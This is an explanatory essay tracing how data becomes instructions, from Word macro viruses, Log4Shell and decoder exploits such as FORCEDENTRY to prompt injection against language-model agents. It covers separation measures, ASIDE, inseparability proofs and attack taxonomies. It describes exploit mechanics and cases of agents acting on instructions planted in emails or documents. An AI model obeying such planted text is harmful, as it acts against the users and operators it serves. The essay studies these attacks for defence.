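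An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Apache had planned to take a little longer to fix it, but on 9 December a security company posted about the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, and Apache released an upgrade the next day. US government analysts gave the flaw the highest possible severity score. Within five days of its disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it, although some of the traffic defenders saw came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems.

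The repair was simple in principle but took several attempts to get right. Apache's developers prepared changes, including one that stopped Log4j from processing lookups in messages by default, so that a recorded string would again be only data. Apache released three more upgrades before the end of December to deal with related flaws. Finding all the copies of Log4j was much harder, because developers had built it into thousands of other products and nobody had a list. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

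The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and said unpatched copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. By July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. This conclusion is tentative because most organisations had no duty to report attacks and many did not collect information about them.

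### Switching interpreters off

Antivirus companies responded to Concept with better scanners, but a scanner could recognise only what it had been programmed to look for. Word users could also restrict macros in general. In 1996, Wells tested two published methods of disabling automatic macros and found that one worked. Another method made Word ask the user before changing the default template, but the prompt did not mention viruses and its default answer was yes.

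Microsoft then added a proper warning. When it was enabled, Word 97 told users that a document contained macros and let them refuse to run them. In Word 2000, the High security setting silently ignored macros unless they came from a source the user had approved. CERT/CC recommended both settings after Melissa. But a warning is a weak defence against a document that seems to come from a colleague, and once a user had let Melissa run, it lowered the protection.

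Macro attacks were rising again by 2016, when Microsoft gave Office 2016 the ability to block macros, as Martin (2016) noted in *Throwback Thursday*. Organisations had to turn this on themselves. The problem was still large six years later. IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cited a finding by the security company Netskope that 31 percent of the malware downloads it blocked were malicious Office files. Another company, Expel, reported that attackers first got in through Word macros or compressed JavaScript files in 82 percent of the cases it classed as leading up to ransomware.

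In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in Office files from the internet by default. Windows attaches a hidden note, called the Mark of the Web, to these files, including email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Office now checks for this note when someone opens a file that contains macros. If the note is there, the macros do not run, and the warning message no longer has a button to enable them. Users can still lift the block through the file's properties, and macros run as before if they carry a trusted publisher's digital signature or if the file is in a folder that the organisation has marked as trusted. The change applies only to Office on Windows.

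Microsoft's decision to block Office macros from the web by default was controversial. The company began a trial release in April 2022 but withdrew the change from its main release in July "based on feedback", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022). Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* (2022) reported that Microsoft resumed the release less than a month later, with clearer instructions for customers who kept files on shared drives. Project was the last application to receive the block, in August 2024.

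The time from discovery to remedy varied enormously.

| Interpreter | First known | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word macros | Concept, August 1995 | Blocked by default in internet files, July 2022 | Almost 27 years |
| Scripts in mail | BubbleBoy, November 1999 | Patch, August 1999 | Patch came three months before the worm |
| Attachments opened by Internet Explorer | Public notice, 29 March 2001 | Patch, same day | None, but Nimda still spread six months later |
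| Log4j lookups | Report to Apache, 24 November 2021 | Upgrade, 10 December 2021 | 16 days |
| Vim modelines | Report to Vim, 29 March 2026 | Patch, 30 March 2026 | One day |
| Git settings, through Emacs | Report to Emacs, 28 March 2026 | Maintainers declined | No fix from Emacs at the time |

The quick fixes removed behaviour that nobody wanted. Microsoft could stop Internet Explorer from launching mislabelled attachments because no customer depended on it. But businesses used macros every day, and Microsoft's hesitation in 2022 suggests that the main obstacle to blocking them was the risk of breaking customers' files. Engineering was a smaller obstacle, since Word 2000 could already ignore macros.

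The remedies that worked did so because engineers could find the interpreter and keep untrusted text from reaching it, without losing the function most people wanted. Word can open a letter without running macros, a mail program can display a message without running scripts, and Log4j can record a name without looking anything up. As Wells explained, a macro is also stored in its own part of the file, so Office can detect one without determining its purpose.

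Confining an interpreter has been less reliable than switching it off. After the Vim flaws of March 2026, David A. Wheeler quoted the Vim manual's advice to "disable modelines before editing untrusted text" on the public oss-security mailing list. That advice assumes users know which text is untrusted before they open it. On the list in April, Wheeler argued that Vim should turn modelines off by default until they were better protected, and then accept only particular settings, each within a permitted range of values.

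## Faulty decoders that let an image or sound take over a device

Concept, BubbleBoy and Log4Shell all used interpreters that developers had built on purpose. Picture and sound decoders are not meant to be interpreters, but a mistake in one can let an outsider choose what the device's processor runs. Every device's processor is itself an interpreter, and nobody can switch it off. Attackers have used such mistakes to take over phones with picture files that the owners never opened.

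### How a memory error turns data into instructions

A picture file contains the image's width and height, and the decoder uses these numbers to work out how much memory to reserve for the pixels. If a number is false and the decoder doesn't check it, the decoder may reserve too little memory and keep copying past the end of the reserved area, overwriting whatever the program stores next to it in memory.

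The false number often comes from an arithmetic mistake called an integer overflow. Computers usually store a whole number in a fixed number of digits, so a total that grows too large wraps round to a small one, like a car's odometer passing 999,999. A hostile file can give sizes whose total wraps round to a small number, so the decoder reserves a tiny area of memory and then copies in far more data than fits.

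The overwritten memory matters because programs store the addresses of code to run next near the data they handle. An attacker who changes one of these addresses can choose which code the processor runs next. In older attacks, this was machine code inside the file. Modern processors can block code from running in memory reserved for data, so attackers now tend to make the processor run fragments of the program's own code in an order they choose.

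Most malformed files only crash the decoder. To take control, an attacker must know in detail what lies beside the overrun memory, which varies with the device and the software version. Memory errors are still common because most decoders are written in C or C++, which do not check by default that a program stays within the memory it reserved. According to a figure cited in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), memory errors cause about 70 percent of serious security issues at organisations such as Microsoft.

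### Windows pictures and Android videos

In September 2004, Microsoft patched a memory error of this kind in the Windows component that decoded JPEG photographs. Viewing a hostile photograph could run an attacker's code with the user's privileges, although the JPEG format has no macros or scripts. Many applications had installed their own copies of the component, so updating Windows did not fix every copy.

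The Windows Metafile (WMF) flaw looked much the same to users but had a different cause. Attackers were exploiting it by the end of December 2005. A metafile stores a picture as a list of drawing commands for Windows to replay, and one old command let the file supply code for Windows to run if a print job was cancelled. Windows ran this code by design, without any memory overrun. In this respect the WMF flaw is more like Word's macros than the JPEG flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 5 January 2006, five days before its regular monthly updates.

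In July 2015, Joshua Drake of the security company Zimperium announced Stagefright, a set of flaws in Android's media library that an attacker could exploit without the victim viewing anything. Some messaging apps fetched and processed a video before the recipient played it, so an attacker needed only a phone number. Google began monthly security updates for its phones the next month, and in 2016 it split Android's media software into several more tightly confined processes.

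### FORCEDENTRY's computer made of drawing commands

Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered an attack it called FORCEDENTRY while examining a Saudi activist's phone that had been infected with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Citizen Lab believed the attack had been in use since at least February 2021, seven months before Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September.

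The file arrived through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and the attacker needed only a phone number or an Apple username. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, worked out how it reached a vulnerable decoder. Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop endlessly, so iMessage made an altered copy of each one before showing the message. The developers had probably intended to copy the file and change one field, but the function they used decoded the picture and redrew it. The library behind that function guessed the format from the file's contents, not its name, so a file ending in ".gif" could be in any of more than 20 formats. Beer and Groß thought this exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code to strangers.

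NSO's file was really a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans. JBIG2 saves space by storing one copy of each letter shape and drawing it wherever a similar letter appears. The decoder can then correct small differences by combining sets of pixels with the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. The code that counted the stored shapes had an integer overflow. The attackers used it to corrupt the decoder's record of the page's height, which let drawing commands read and change memory beyond the page.

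The attackers still needed to search the phone's memory and calculate addresses in it. JBIG2 has no scripting language, so they used its logical operations instead. XOR with 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it works as NOT. An AND followed by that NOT makes a NAND gate, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any digital circuit. The file's 70,000 or more drawing commands defined a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator, and the next stage of the attack ran on it.

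Each command was a legitimate JBIG2 operation. As long as the decoder kept drawing within the page's limits, a hostile sequence could at worst produce a strange picture. Once those limits failed, the same commands amounted to a programming language.

Even NSO's attacks are not typically this ingenious. Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later attack that used a WebP image. The image caused the decoder to write a single value past the end of a table, and then decoding failed. It did not contain another computer built out of image features, as the analyst had expected.

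### Voice messages that nobody had played

Android's zero-click attack surface, the code an attacker can reach without any action by the user, grew when Google's Messages app began transcribing incoming audio before the user opened the message. Project Zero found that a second process on the Pixel 9 also decoded the audio, apparently to make messages searchable.

Both processes could use every audio decoder on the phone, including Dolby's Unified Decoder, which handles formats used mostly for films and television. Android phones have no software for recording in those formats, so an ordinary voice message would almost never need that decoder. Supporting Dolby's formats therefore added practically nothing to the usefulness of transcription.

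The Dolby format sets no limit on the stated size of one block of metadata. Dolby's code rounded this size up before reserving memory and did not check for an integer overflow, so a huge stated size could cause it to reserve very little memory. Project Zero used a malicious audio file to run its own code in the confined process that decodes media. The team then took control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a flaw in BigWave, a hardware driver that the process could access. It built the whole attack because phone makers and other researchers had questioned whether such flaws were exploitable, and whether anyone but the richest attackers could exploit them.

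Project Zero (2026) then did the same on the Pixel 10. The Dolby attack was fairly easy to adapt. The newer phone did not have BigWave, but the same developers had written a driver for its video hardware, and that driver had a worse flaw that let a program map any amount of the phone's physical memory, including the kernel.

| Flaw | Time to find | Time to exploit | From report to Pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
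| Dolby decoder | Under two days, after about three weeks' preparation | Eight person-weeks | 193 days |
| BigWave driver, Pixel 9 | Under one day, after about four weeks building an analysis tool | Three weeks for a basic demonstration | 200 days |
| Video driver, Pixel 10 | Two hours | Under one day | 71 days |

Some of the most experienced people in the field carried out these demonstrations, and a less skilled team would presumably need longer. The figures also leave out the team's earlier reviews of other audio decoders, which had mixed results. Even so, Project Zero concluded that a well-resourced attacker could find the flaws for such an attack in person-weeks, and was surprised at how little effort was needed.

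### Patches, sandboxes and fewer formats

The fix for the Dolby flaw took months to reach phones. Project Zero reported the flaw on 26 June 2025 and published it on 15 October. Samsung was the first phone maker to ship a fix, on 12 November, 139 days after the report. Google shipped one for its Pixel phones on 5 January 2026, 82 days after the flaw became public. Google said it had not received the corrected decoder from Dolby until 8 October, which explains some of the delay but not the three months after that.

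The severity ratings probably made matters worse. Dolby's advisory said the flaw usually made the media player crash or restart, but Project Zero objected that this is true of even the most serious memory errors. Android rated the flaw Moderate because the decoder ran in a confined process, while Samsung rated it Critical. Android also rated the BigWave flaw Moderate at first, apparently because an attacker would already have to be inside such a process to use it. Each Moderate rating made some sense if the other component was sound, but together the two flaws let an attacker take over the phone. Android has since changed its rules so that it will rate future flaws like Dolby's as Critical, and it rated the Pixel 10 driver flaw High from the start.

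Phones from other makers may wait longer still, because mobile operators have to approve many updates and some manufacturers are slow to issue them. Google can update certain system libraries directly through its app store, but not the Dolby decoder, because it isn't shipped as part of Android.

Sandboxing decoders is meant to limit the damage while a flaw remains unpatched. Apple had built a sandbox called BlastDoor to handle incoming messages, but the GIF-copying code ran outside it. That code had its own sandbox, and the second stage of FORCEDENTRY, the subject of Beer and Groß (2022), broke out of it. On the Pixel 9, a single driver flaw was enough to get from the media process to the kernel. Attackers can escape a sandbox through flaws in the software it leaves within reach, and Google's threat analysts had found attackers exploiting 16 Android driver flaws since 2023.

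Defences can also be missing without anyone noticing. Android's public source code includes a filter that limits the requests the Dolby process can make to the kernel. Several other Android 16 phones enforced this filter, but the Pixel 9 didn't. Project Zero estimated that it would have added at least a person-month to the work. Placing the kernel at an unpredictable address would have added about six weeks to the driver attack, but a problem known since 2016 had made this ineffective on Pixel phones, and the Android and Linux developers had made fixing it a low priority.

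Cutting the number of formats that software decodes automatically takes less work, and users lose very little when the formats are rare. Apple did this after FORCEDENTRY. It moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor in iOS 15, and for people still on iOS 14 it limited the formats that the old code could decode. Project Zero recommended the same for the Dolby decoder, which could still play films if it no longer processed messages from strangers.

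Some users can turn on stronger protections. Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022 for people who expect to be targets of spyware, blocks most types of message attachment, and Apple confirmed that it would have stopped BLASTPASS. Android's Advanced Protection mode turns on memory tagging, a hardware check that catches many memory errors as they happen. The Pixel 8 and later Pixels have the hardware, but the check stays off unless the user turns on that mode. Both modes depend on people knowing that they are at risk, and Lockdown Mode also disables some features.

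### Ruling out the error itself

The Dolby decoder also runs on iPhones and Macs, where Project Zero had not managed to exploit the flaw. Apple had compiled it with an option that adds a bounds check, so the program stops when it tries to write outside its memory. The flaw remains, but an attacker can do little with it beyond crashing the decoder. Memory-safe languages such as Rust have this kind of check built in, and Project Zero suggested rewriting Android's most vulnerable drivers in one. Rewriting drivers is slow, though, and a safe language cannot supply every check. The Pixel 10 driver requested too large a region of memory from the kernel, and a programmer could write the same request in Rust unless the surrounding code prevented it.

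Developers also look for memory errors by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can miss a flaw that only a very unusual file triggers, and Project Zero doubted that it would have caught the Dolby flaw. A formal proof covers every input, but until recently such proofs took experts years, so few decoders had them.

That changed in 2026, when Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) on 22 October. It describes a project with the company Theorem, lasting a few weeks, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the project started from 239 existing fuzz tests, each of which passes input to some part of a library. For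 each one, Claude proved that the test program would finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The kernel of the proof system Rocq, a small trusted program, checked the proofs.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technical news report, reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the proofs therefore apply to repaired versions of the libraries, and users of older versions don't benefit until they update.

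The proofs hold within a model of the computer in which each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in. The project did not cover errors from several threads running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, faulty hardware, or parts of a library that the tests never call. Most phones have Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so a RISC-V proof does not automatically apply to them. The method is spreading to other processors. Eight days later, Leip (2026) announced a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers and harder to model, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

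Proofs about compiled code don't require anyone to trust the compiler. Shlyakhtun and colleagues instead worked from C source code to verify parts of liblzma, a decompression library. AI agents wrote the proofs, and humans approved every statement of what the code should do. The largest function has 338 lines of C, and its proof has 183,268 lines. The proofs took the agents 1,595 sessions over 70 days. Each proof assumes that the rest of the program calls the function correctly, and the researchers had to restructure the largest function because their tools could not handle its original form.

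The same library also faced a threat that memory-safety proofs do not address. In 2024, someone used its build and release process to insert a backdoor that did not depend on a memory error.

### Designed and accidental interpreters

An interpreter built on purpose can be triggered by a valid file. Concept spread in well-formed Word documents, and its author needed to know only the macro language. A decoder becomes an interpreter by accident, when a malformed file breaks an assumption in a particular version of the code. The attacker must therefore tailor the file to the device, as Project Zero had to do again for the Pixel 10. This makes such attacks expensive to develop, which helps explain why NSO could sell them to governments. Once built, they require less action from the victim than Melissa did, because the software decodes the file automatically.

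Plain text can be enough to compromise a system through some features designed to interpret it, such as Vim's modelines and Log4j's lookups, if the text follows their syntax. Attacks on decoders usually need a binary file with a complex internal structure, but the 1998 mail programs mishandled an attachment name that was too long, and any software that draws text on a screen might contain a similar error. Unlike a language model, none of these decoders responded to what a sentence meant.

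The two kinds also differ in what a repair achieves. Adding the missing check to a decoder removes that flaw completely without disabling anything users want, but the next decoder written in C may have another. Bounds checks, safe languages and proofs can remove the whole class of error, because developers can state exactly what a decoder must never do, such as write outside its own memory. A designed interpreter has no equivalent rule, since a welcome macro and a hostile one may use the same commands. Melissa relied on no error in Word, so even a perfect proof that Word ran its macro language correctly would not have stopped it.

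## The theory of whether a language model can keep instructions apart from data

Word couldn't tell a macro its user wanted from a hostile one like Melissa. Computer scientists were working on versions of this problem years before Melissa appeared. Much of what they found applies to language models, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can build a model that processes a stranger's text without ever following instructions in it.

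### Viruses, deputies and weird machines

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself. Cohen named three properties that together let a virus reach every user of a system: users share information; sharing is transitive, so whatever can pass from A to B and from B to C can pass from A to C; and interpretation is general, meaning that a recipient can run any information as a program. In five trials on a Unix computer, Cohen's experimental virus gained full rights over the system in under an hour each time, without using any software flaw.

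A system without general interpretation can be safe, but Cohen thought scientists and programmers could hardly use one. Cohen's example was a system that could only display files. It could not modify anything, so no virus could infect it. Cohen suggested that a mail system might work like this, as long as information could pass from it to other applications only through the user. The Good Times advice relied on the same arrangement seven years later. An AI agent ends this arrangement because the same software reads the mail and operates the other applications.

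Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without mistakes. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that ran the detector on itself and infected other programs only when the verdict was "not a virus". Either verdict would be wrong. The proof concerns programs, so it does not directly apply to filters that search prose for hostile instructions, although a hostile instruction is even less clearly defined than a virus.

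In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The directory also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

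Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare and the user. When the compiler asked to write a file, it could not specify which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved this, because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and Tymshare kept adding sensitive files to it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and permits its use. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing records could not supply a capability for them. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also gave the first formal definition of a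 program free of confused deputy attacks.

In another line of work, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, proposed using the mathematics of grammars to make software safer. Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"*, summed up the idea as "Every Input Is a Program". Input drives the software that processes it from one state to the next, just as a program drives a processor. If the format is complicated and programmers have improvised the code that handles it, nobody can predict all the states that an input might cause. The software then becomes what they called a "weird machine", which hostile input can program. The computer that NSO's engineers built out of JBIG2 drawing commands is an example.

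Their remedy was to keep input languages simple enough for a program to check completely. A program can check a regular language, the simplest kind, with a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. A context-free language also allows nested structures, and programmers can still verify the code that processes it. With more complex languages, predicting what an input will do becomes difficult or impossible. English is far more complex, and people use language models because they accept ordinary English, so restricting a model's input to a checkable language would remove most of its value.

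### Why a prompt has no parameterised query

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that security engineers were drawing false comfort from their success against SQL injection. To see why, suppose that a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. In the unsafe design, the website pastes the visitor's text into a database command, and the right punctuation can make the database treat part of that text as more of the command. A parameterised query works differently:

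1. The website sends the database a command with a blank where the author's name will go.
2. The database parses the command and fixes what it will do, which is to find the books whose author matches a value.
3. The website supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value.
4. The database compares the text with the authors' names. It never parses the text as a command, so no wording can change what it fixed in step 2.

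A visitor who types a command to delete the catalogue gets no results, because no author has that name.

A prompt for summarizing an email looks similar at first, since the developer writes an instruction with a blank for the message:

1. The software fills in the blank and converts everything into one sequence of tokens.
2. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

The model's task is not fixed before it processes the email. The developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens, and they work only if the model happens to treat the marked text as data when it predicts its output.

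David C therefore called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler because a programmer could point to the line of code that used each authority, but a model has no such lines. In David C's account, filters, training and markers are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, and became rare once better defaults spread. David C expects a similar wave of breaches from AI applications, but doubts that a similar fix will follow.

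David C wrote flatly that current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. The claim that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated is a forecast. It does not follow from next-token prediction alone, because ordinary computer memory doesn't inherently distinguish code from data either, and engineers added data execution prevention, which stops processors from running code in memory reserved for data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes research on prompt injection as an attempt to do the same for language models. Whether this is possible is partly a question for experiments.

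### A measure of separation

In one demonstration, researchers told an email assistant built on Microsoft's Phi-3 model to summarize some messages and never to act on requests in them. One message was a friendly invitation to a team event, with no malicious intent. It included a request for a reply to confirm that it had arrived, and the assistant tried to send one.

The example comes from Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, who proposed the first formal measure of this failure. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, instructions and data. Take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task. Run the model once with the probe in the data and once with it in the instructions. The separation score is the average difference between the results:

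sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Here D measures the distance between two probability distributions over outputs. A model that simply joins its two inputs behaves identically in both runs and scores zero. A model scores high if it carries out instructions only when they are in the right place.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore used probes whose answers contain a telltale word. In one test, the task is to judge whether a remark about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" appears in the output only if the model has answered the probe. The practical score is how often the telltale word is absent when the probe is in the data, counting only cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions. The test set contains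 9,160 such combinations.

None of the nine models tested reliably separated instructions from data. Scores ranged from 13.3 percent for a small version of Phi-3 to 73.2 percent for Google's Gemma-2B, and GPT-4 scored 20.8 percent. Within a model family, the more capable model usually did worse. The researchers suspected that weaker models ignored the probe because they could not manage two tasks at once.

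They then tried three remedies. The table gives averages for the seven models with public weights. Utility is the share of probes that a model carried out when they were part of its instructions.

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best of several prompt wordings | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

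After further training, the models ignored planted instructions, but they also ignored many real ones. GPT-4 was an exception, reaching 95.3 percent separation and 96.6 percent utility with the best prompt wording. It may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to write much of the test material, and it still answered hundreds of probes that it should not have answered.

These models are now far out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The definition has dated less, and it shows how high a standard the comparison with databases sets. A parameterised query would score 100 percent against any input, including one that an attacker had spent months refining. The probes were harmless questions that nobody had tuned to the model. Zverev and colleagues acknowledged that experiments of this kind can never prove separation impossible, and guessed that the real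 solution would need a change in architecture.

### Marking data inside the model

One early design, StruQ, puts prompts and data into separate channels and trains a model to follow only the prompt channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) calls the idea conceptually strong but notes that it requires retraining, which is difficult for a business that rents a closed model. The separation also depends on how well training teaches the model to respect the channels.

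*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed the model itself. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email, and the model has to infer the difference from context. In ASIDE, the surrounding software marks which tokens are data, and the model rotates their embeddings by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters to train, so developers can apply it to an existing model and train it briefly on ordinary examples. The software labels text according to where it came from, so nothing written in an email can change the label.

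The researchers tested ASIDE on six open models and compared it with the same models trained to recognise markers around the data. ASIDE raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness. Planted instructions also succeeded less often, even though the training included no attacks. The average success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set of attacks and from 45 to 36 percent on another. Against Llama 2 7B, however, attacks from the second set succeeded slightly more often with ASIDE than without it.

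The team also examined the models' internal states. With ASIDE, a simple classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100 percent accuracy from the first layer. With ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data, accuracy also started at 100 percent but fell in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model. An ASIDE model followed planted text almost twice as often when the researchers gave that text the embeddings of instructions, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement.

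These results also show where the comparison with data execution prevention fails. A processor will not run memory marked as data, whatever it contains. ASIDE marks data reliably, but how the model responds to the mark depends on training. The models still obeyed some of the marked text, even though the label could be identified perfectly inside the network.

Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges in which the role of each piece of text was clear in advance. An agent may work through dozens of rounds, and its summary of an email in one round becomes part of its context in the next. It is not obvious how to label that summary. In mid-2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* still described typed context regions and attention that accounts for a token's origin as directions for research. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*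 found no widely adopted way to separate instructions from data in language models.

### "Not enforced" and "cannot be built"

It is well established that no boundary is enforced today. Whether one could be is a separate matter, and the most direct attempt at an answer comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They studied models that pass trusted and untrusted text through the same internal machinery and use the result to make control decisions, such as whether to call a tool. They asked whether such a model can guarantee "semantic-faithful control". This requires that if two untrusted texts u and u′ have the same meaning, then for every trusted instruction s the model makes the same control decisions C:

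if u ≡ u′, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

A model fails this test if, for example, it refuses a request in plain words but complies when someone adds a string of meaningless characters. Pant and colleagues proved that no mechanism working only inside the shared machinery can guarantee the property. Their argument has three parts:

- **Origin.** The lowest possible error in working out whether a piece of text was trusted, from its internal representation alone, is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when trusted and untrusted text have identical distributions of representations and 1 when the two never overlap. Common words have the same embedding in both, so at the input the error cannot be zero.
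- **Exposure.** Attention, the step in which a model combines information from different parts of the sequence, mixes untrusted text into the states that determine control decisions.
- **Coverage.** The same meaning has endless possible encodings. Training covers a finite number of them, so it cannot certify that the model will treat the rest alike.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. For the model's deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume that trusted and untrusted representations overlap, and ASIDE's classifier results suggest that designers can at least reduce the overlap. Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An agent that forwarded its user's files whenever an email contained a request for them, however worded, would satisfy semantic-faithful control perfectly. We also cannot infer from the lack of a guarantee how often a model will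 fail, or how hard an attacker must work to make it fail.

Pant and colleagues also list designs to which the theorem does not apply. A system could process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks with a narrow connection between them, block attention from untrusted text to the parts of the model that make control decisions, or leave those decisions to ordinary software outside the model. The theorem therefore supports the claim that training alone cannot guarantee a boundary between instructions and data in models of the present design, but not the claim that an AI system can never have one.

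*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, makes the stronger prediction that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The researchers present this as a conjecture, based on the record of attacks on image classifiers and then on language models, in which attackers kept succeeding with little extra effort. That record is a good reason not to rely on the next such defence to protect anything valuable, but it doesn't rule out that a design nobody has tried could work.

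### Where the boundary should go

The designer of the library website knew in advance that an author's name would always be a value. The designer of an agent often doesn't know in advance whether a piece of text will be data or an instruction, as with the email about the spring budget. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is material to summarize if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

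Whether an instruction is an attack also depends on who sent it. An email asking for details of a company's stock market flotation may be routine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. But Chang and colleagues point out that an instruction is not authorised just because its source is trusted, since the colleague may be dishonest or someone may have tampered with the message.

One classification of attacks has nine dimensions, each with two categories. Three concern the planted text: whether it comes in one piece or several, whether a reviewer could understand it without decoding it, and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Three depend on the user's task: whether the text is on the same topic, whether it is meant to change which actions the agent takes or only their content, and whether the original task still gets done. The last three depend on the system: whether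 its policy treats the source as trusted, whether the user can see the text, and whether the attack is meant to change something the agent retains for later. A filter that examines only the text therefore lacks the information to classify an attack on the last six dimensions.

Cohen's problem of transitive sharing returns when an agent retains information. The agent may store a rule from a stranger's document without the label that correctly marked the text as untrusted, then later retrieve the rule as trusted guidance.

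Labelling all outside text as data would not be a full solution, because users often want agents to act on what they find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares such agents to web browsers, which regularly load new code while displaying a page. Browsers manage the risk by recording where each script came from and limiting what it can do. Agents similarly take instructions from tool descriptions and downloadable skills, but the origin of an instruction is harder to establish, and limits on its authority are missing or only probabilistic.

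Perfectly separating instructions from data would also do nothing about slanted material. It would have stopped the attack Wang and colleagues tested, in which a supplier planted instructions to the assistant, but it would not stop an ordinary one-sided advertisement.

### Scams, training and old remedies

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information. In December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

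OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early attacks were often bare commands on a web page, and that models have become less vulnerable to them. The most effective recent attacks look like plausible work emails, with invented background and false claims that the assistant has permission. To catch these, a filter would have to detect lies, often without the context it needs. OpenAI therefore compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer provides rules, expects some customers to deceive the employee anyway, and limits how much one employee can refund.

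The technology news site The Decoder objected that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the model's architecture. The objection fits the Phi-3 assistant, which tried to answer a friendly email that contained no deception. A human clerk may believe a customer's lie but rarely mistakes the customer's letter for an order from the manager. The objection fits the newer attacks less well. When an email falsely claims that the user has approved something, even an agent that knows the email came from outside must judge whether the claim is true, and human staff have the same difficulty.

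The comparison also understates the problem of scale. A swindler has to fool each clerk separately, but a message that works on one copy of a model may work on thousands. In practice, OpenAI and David C both want ordinary software to limit what a deceived agent can do. They disagree more about the future. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but concedes that using one may not always be feasible or affordable. David C considers the confusion between instructions and data inherent in the technology.

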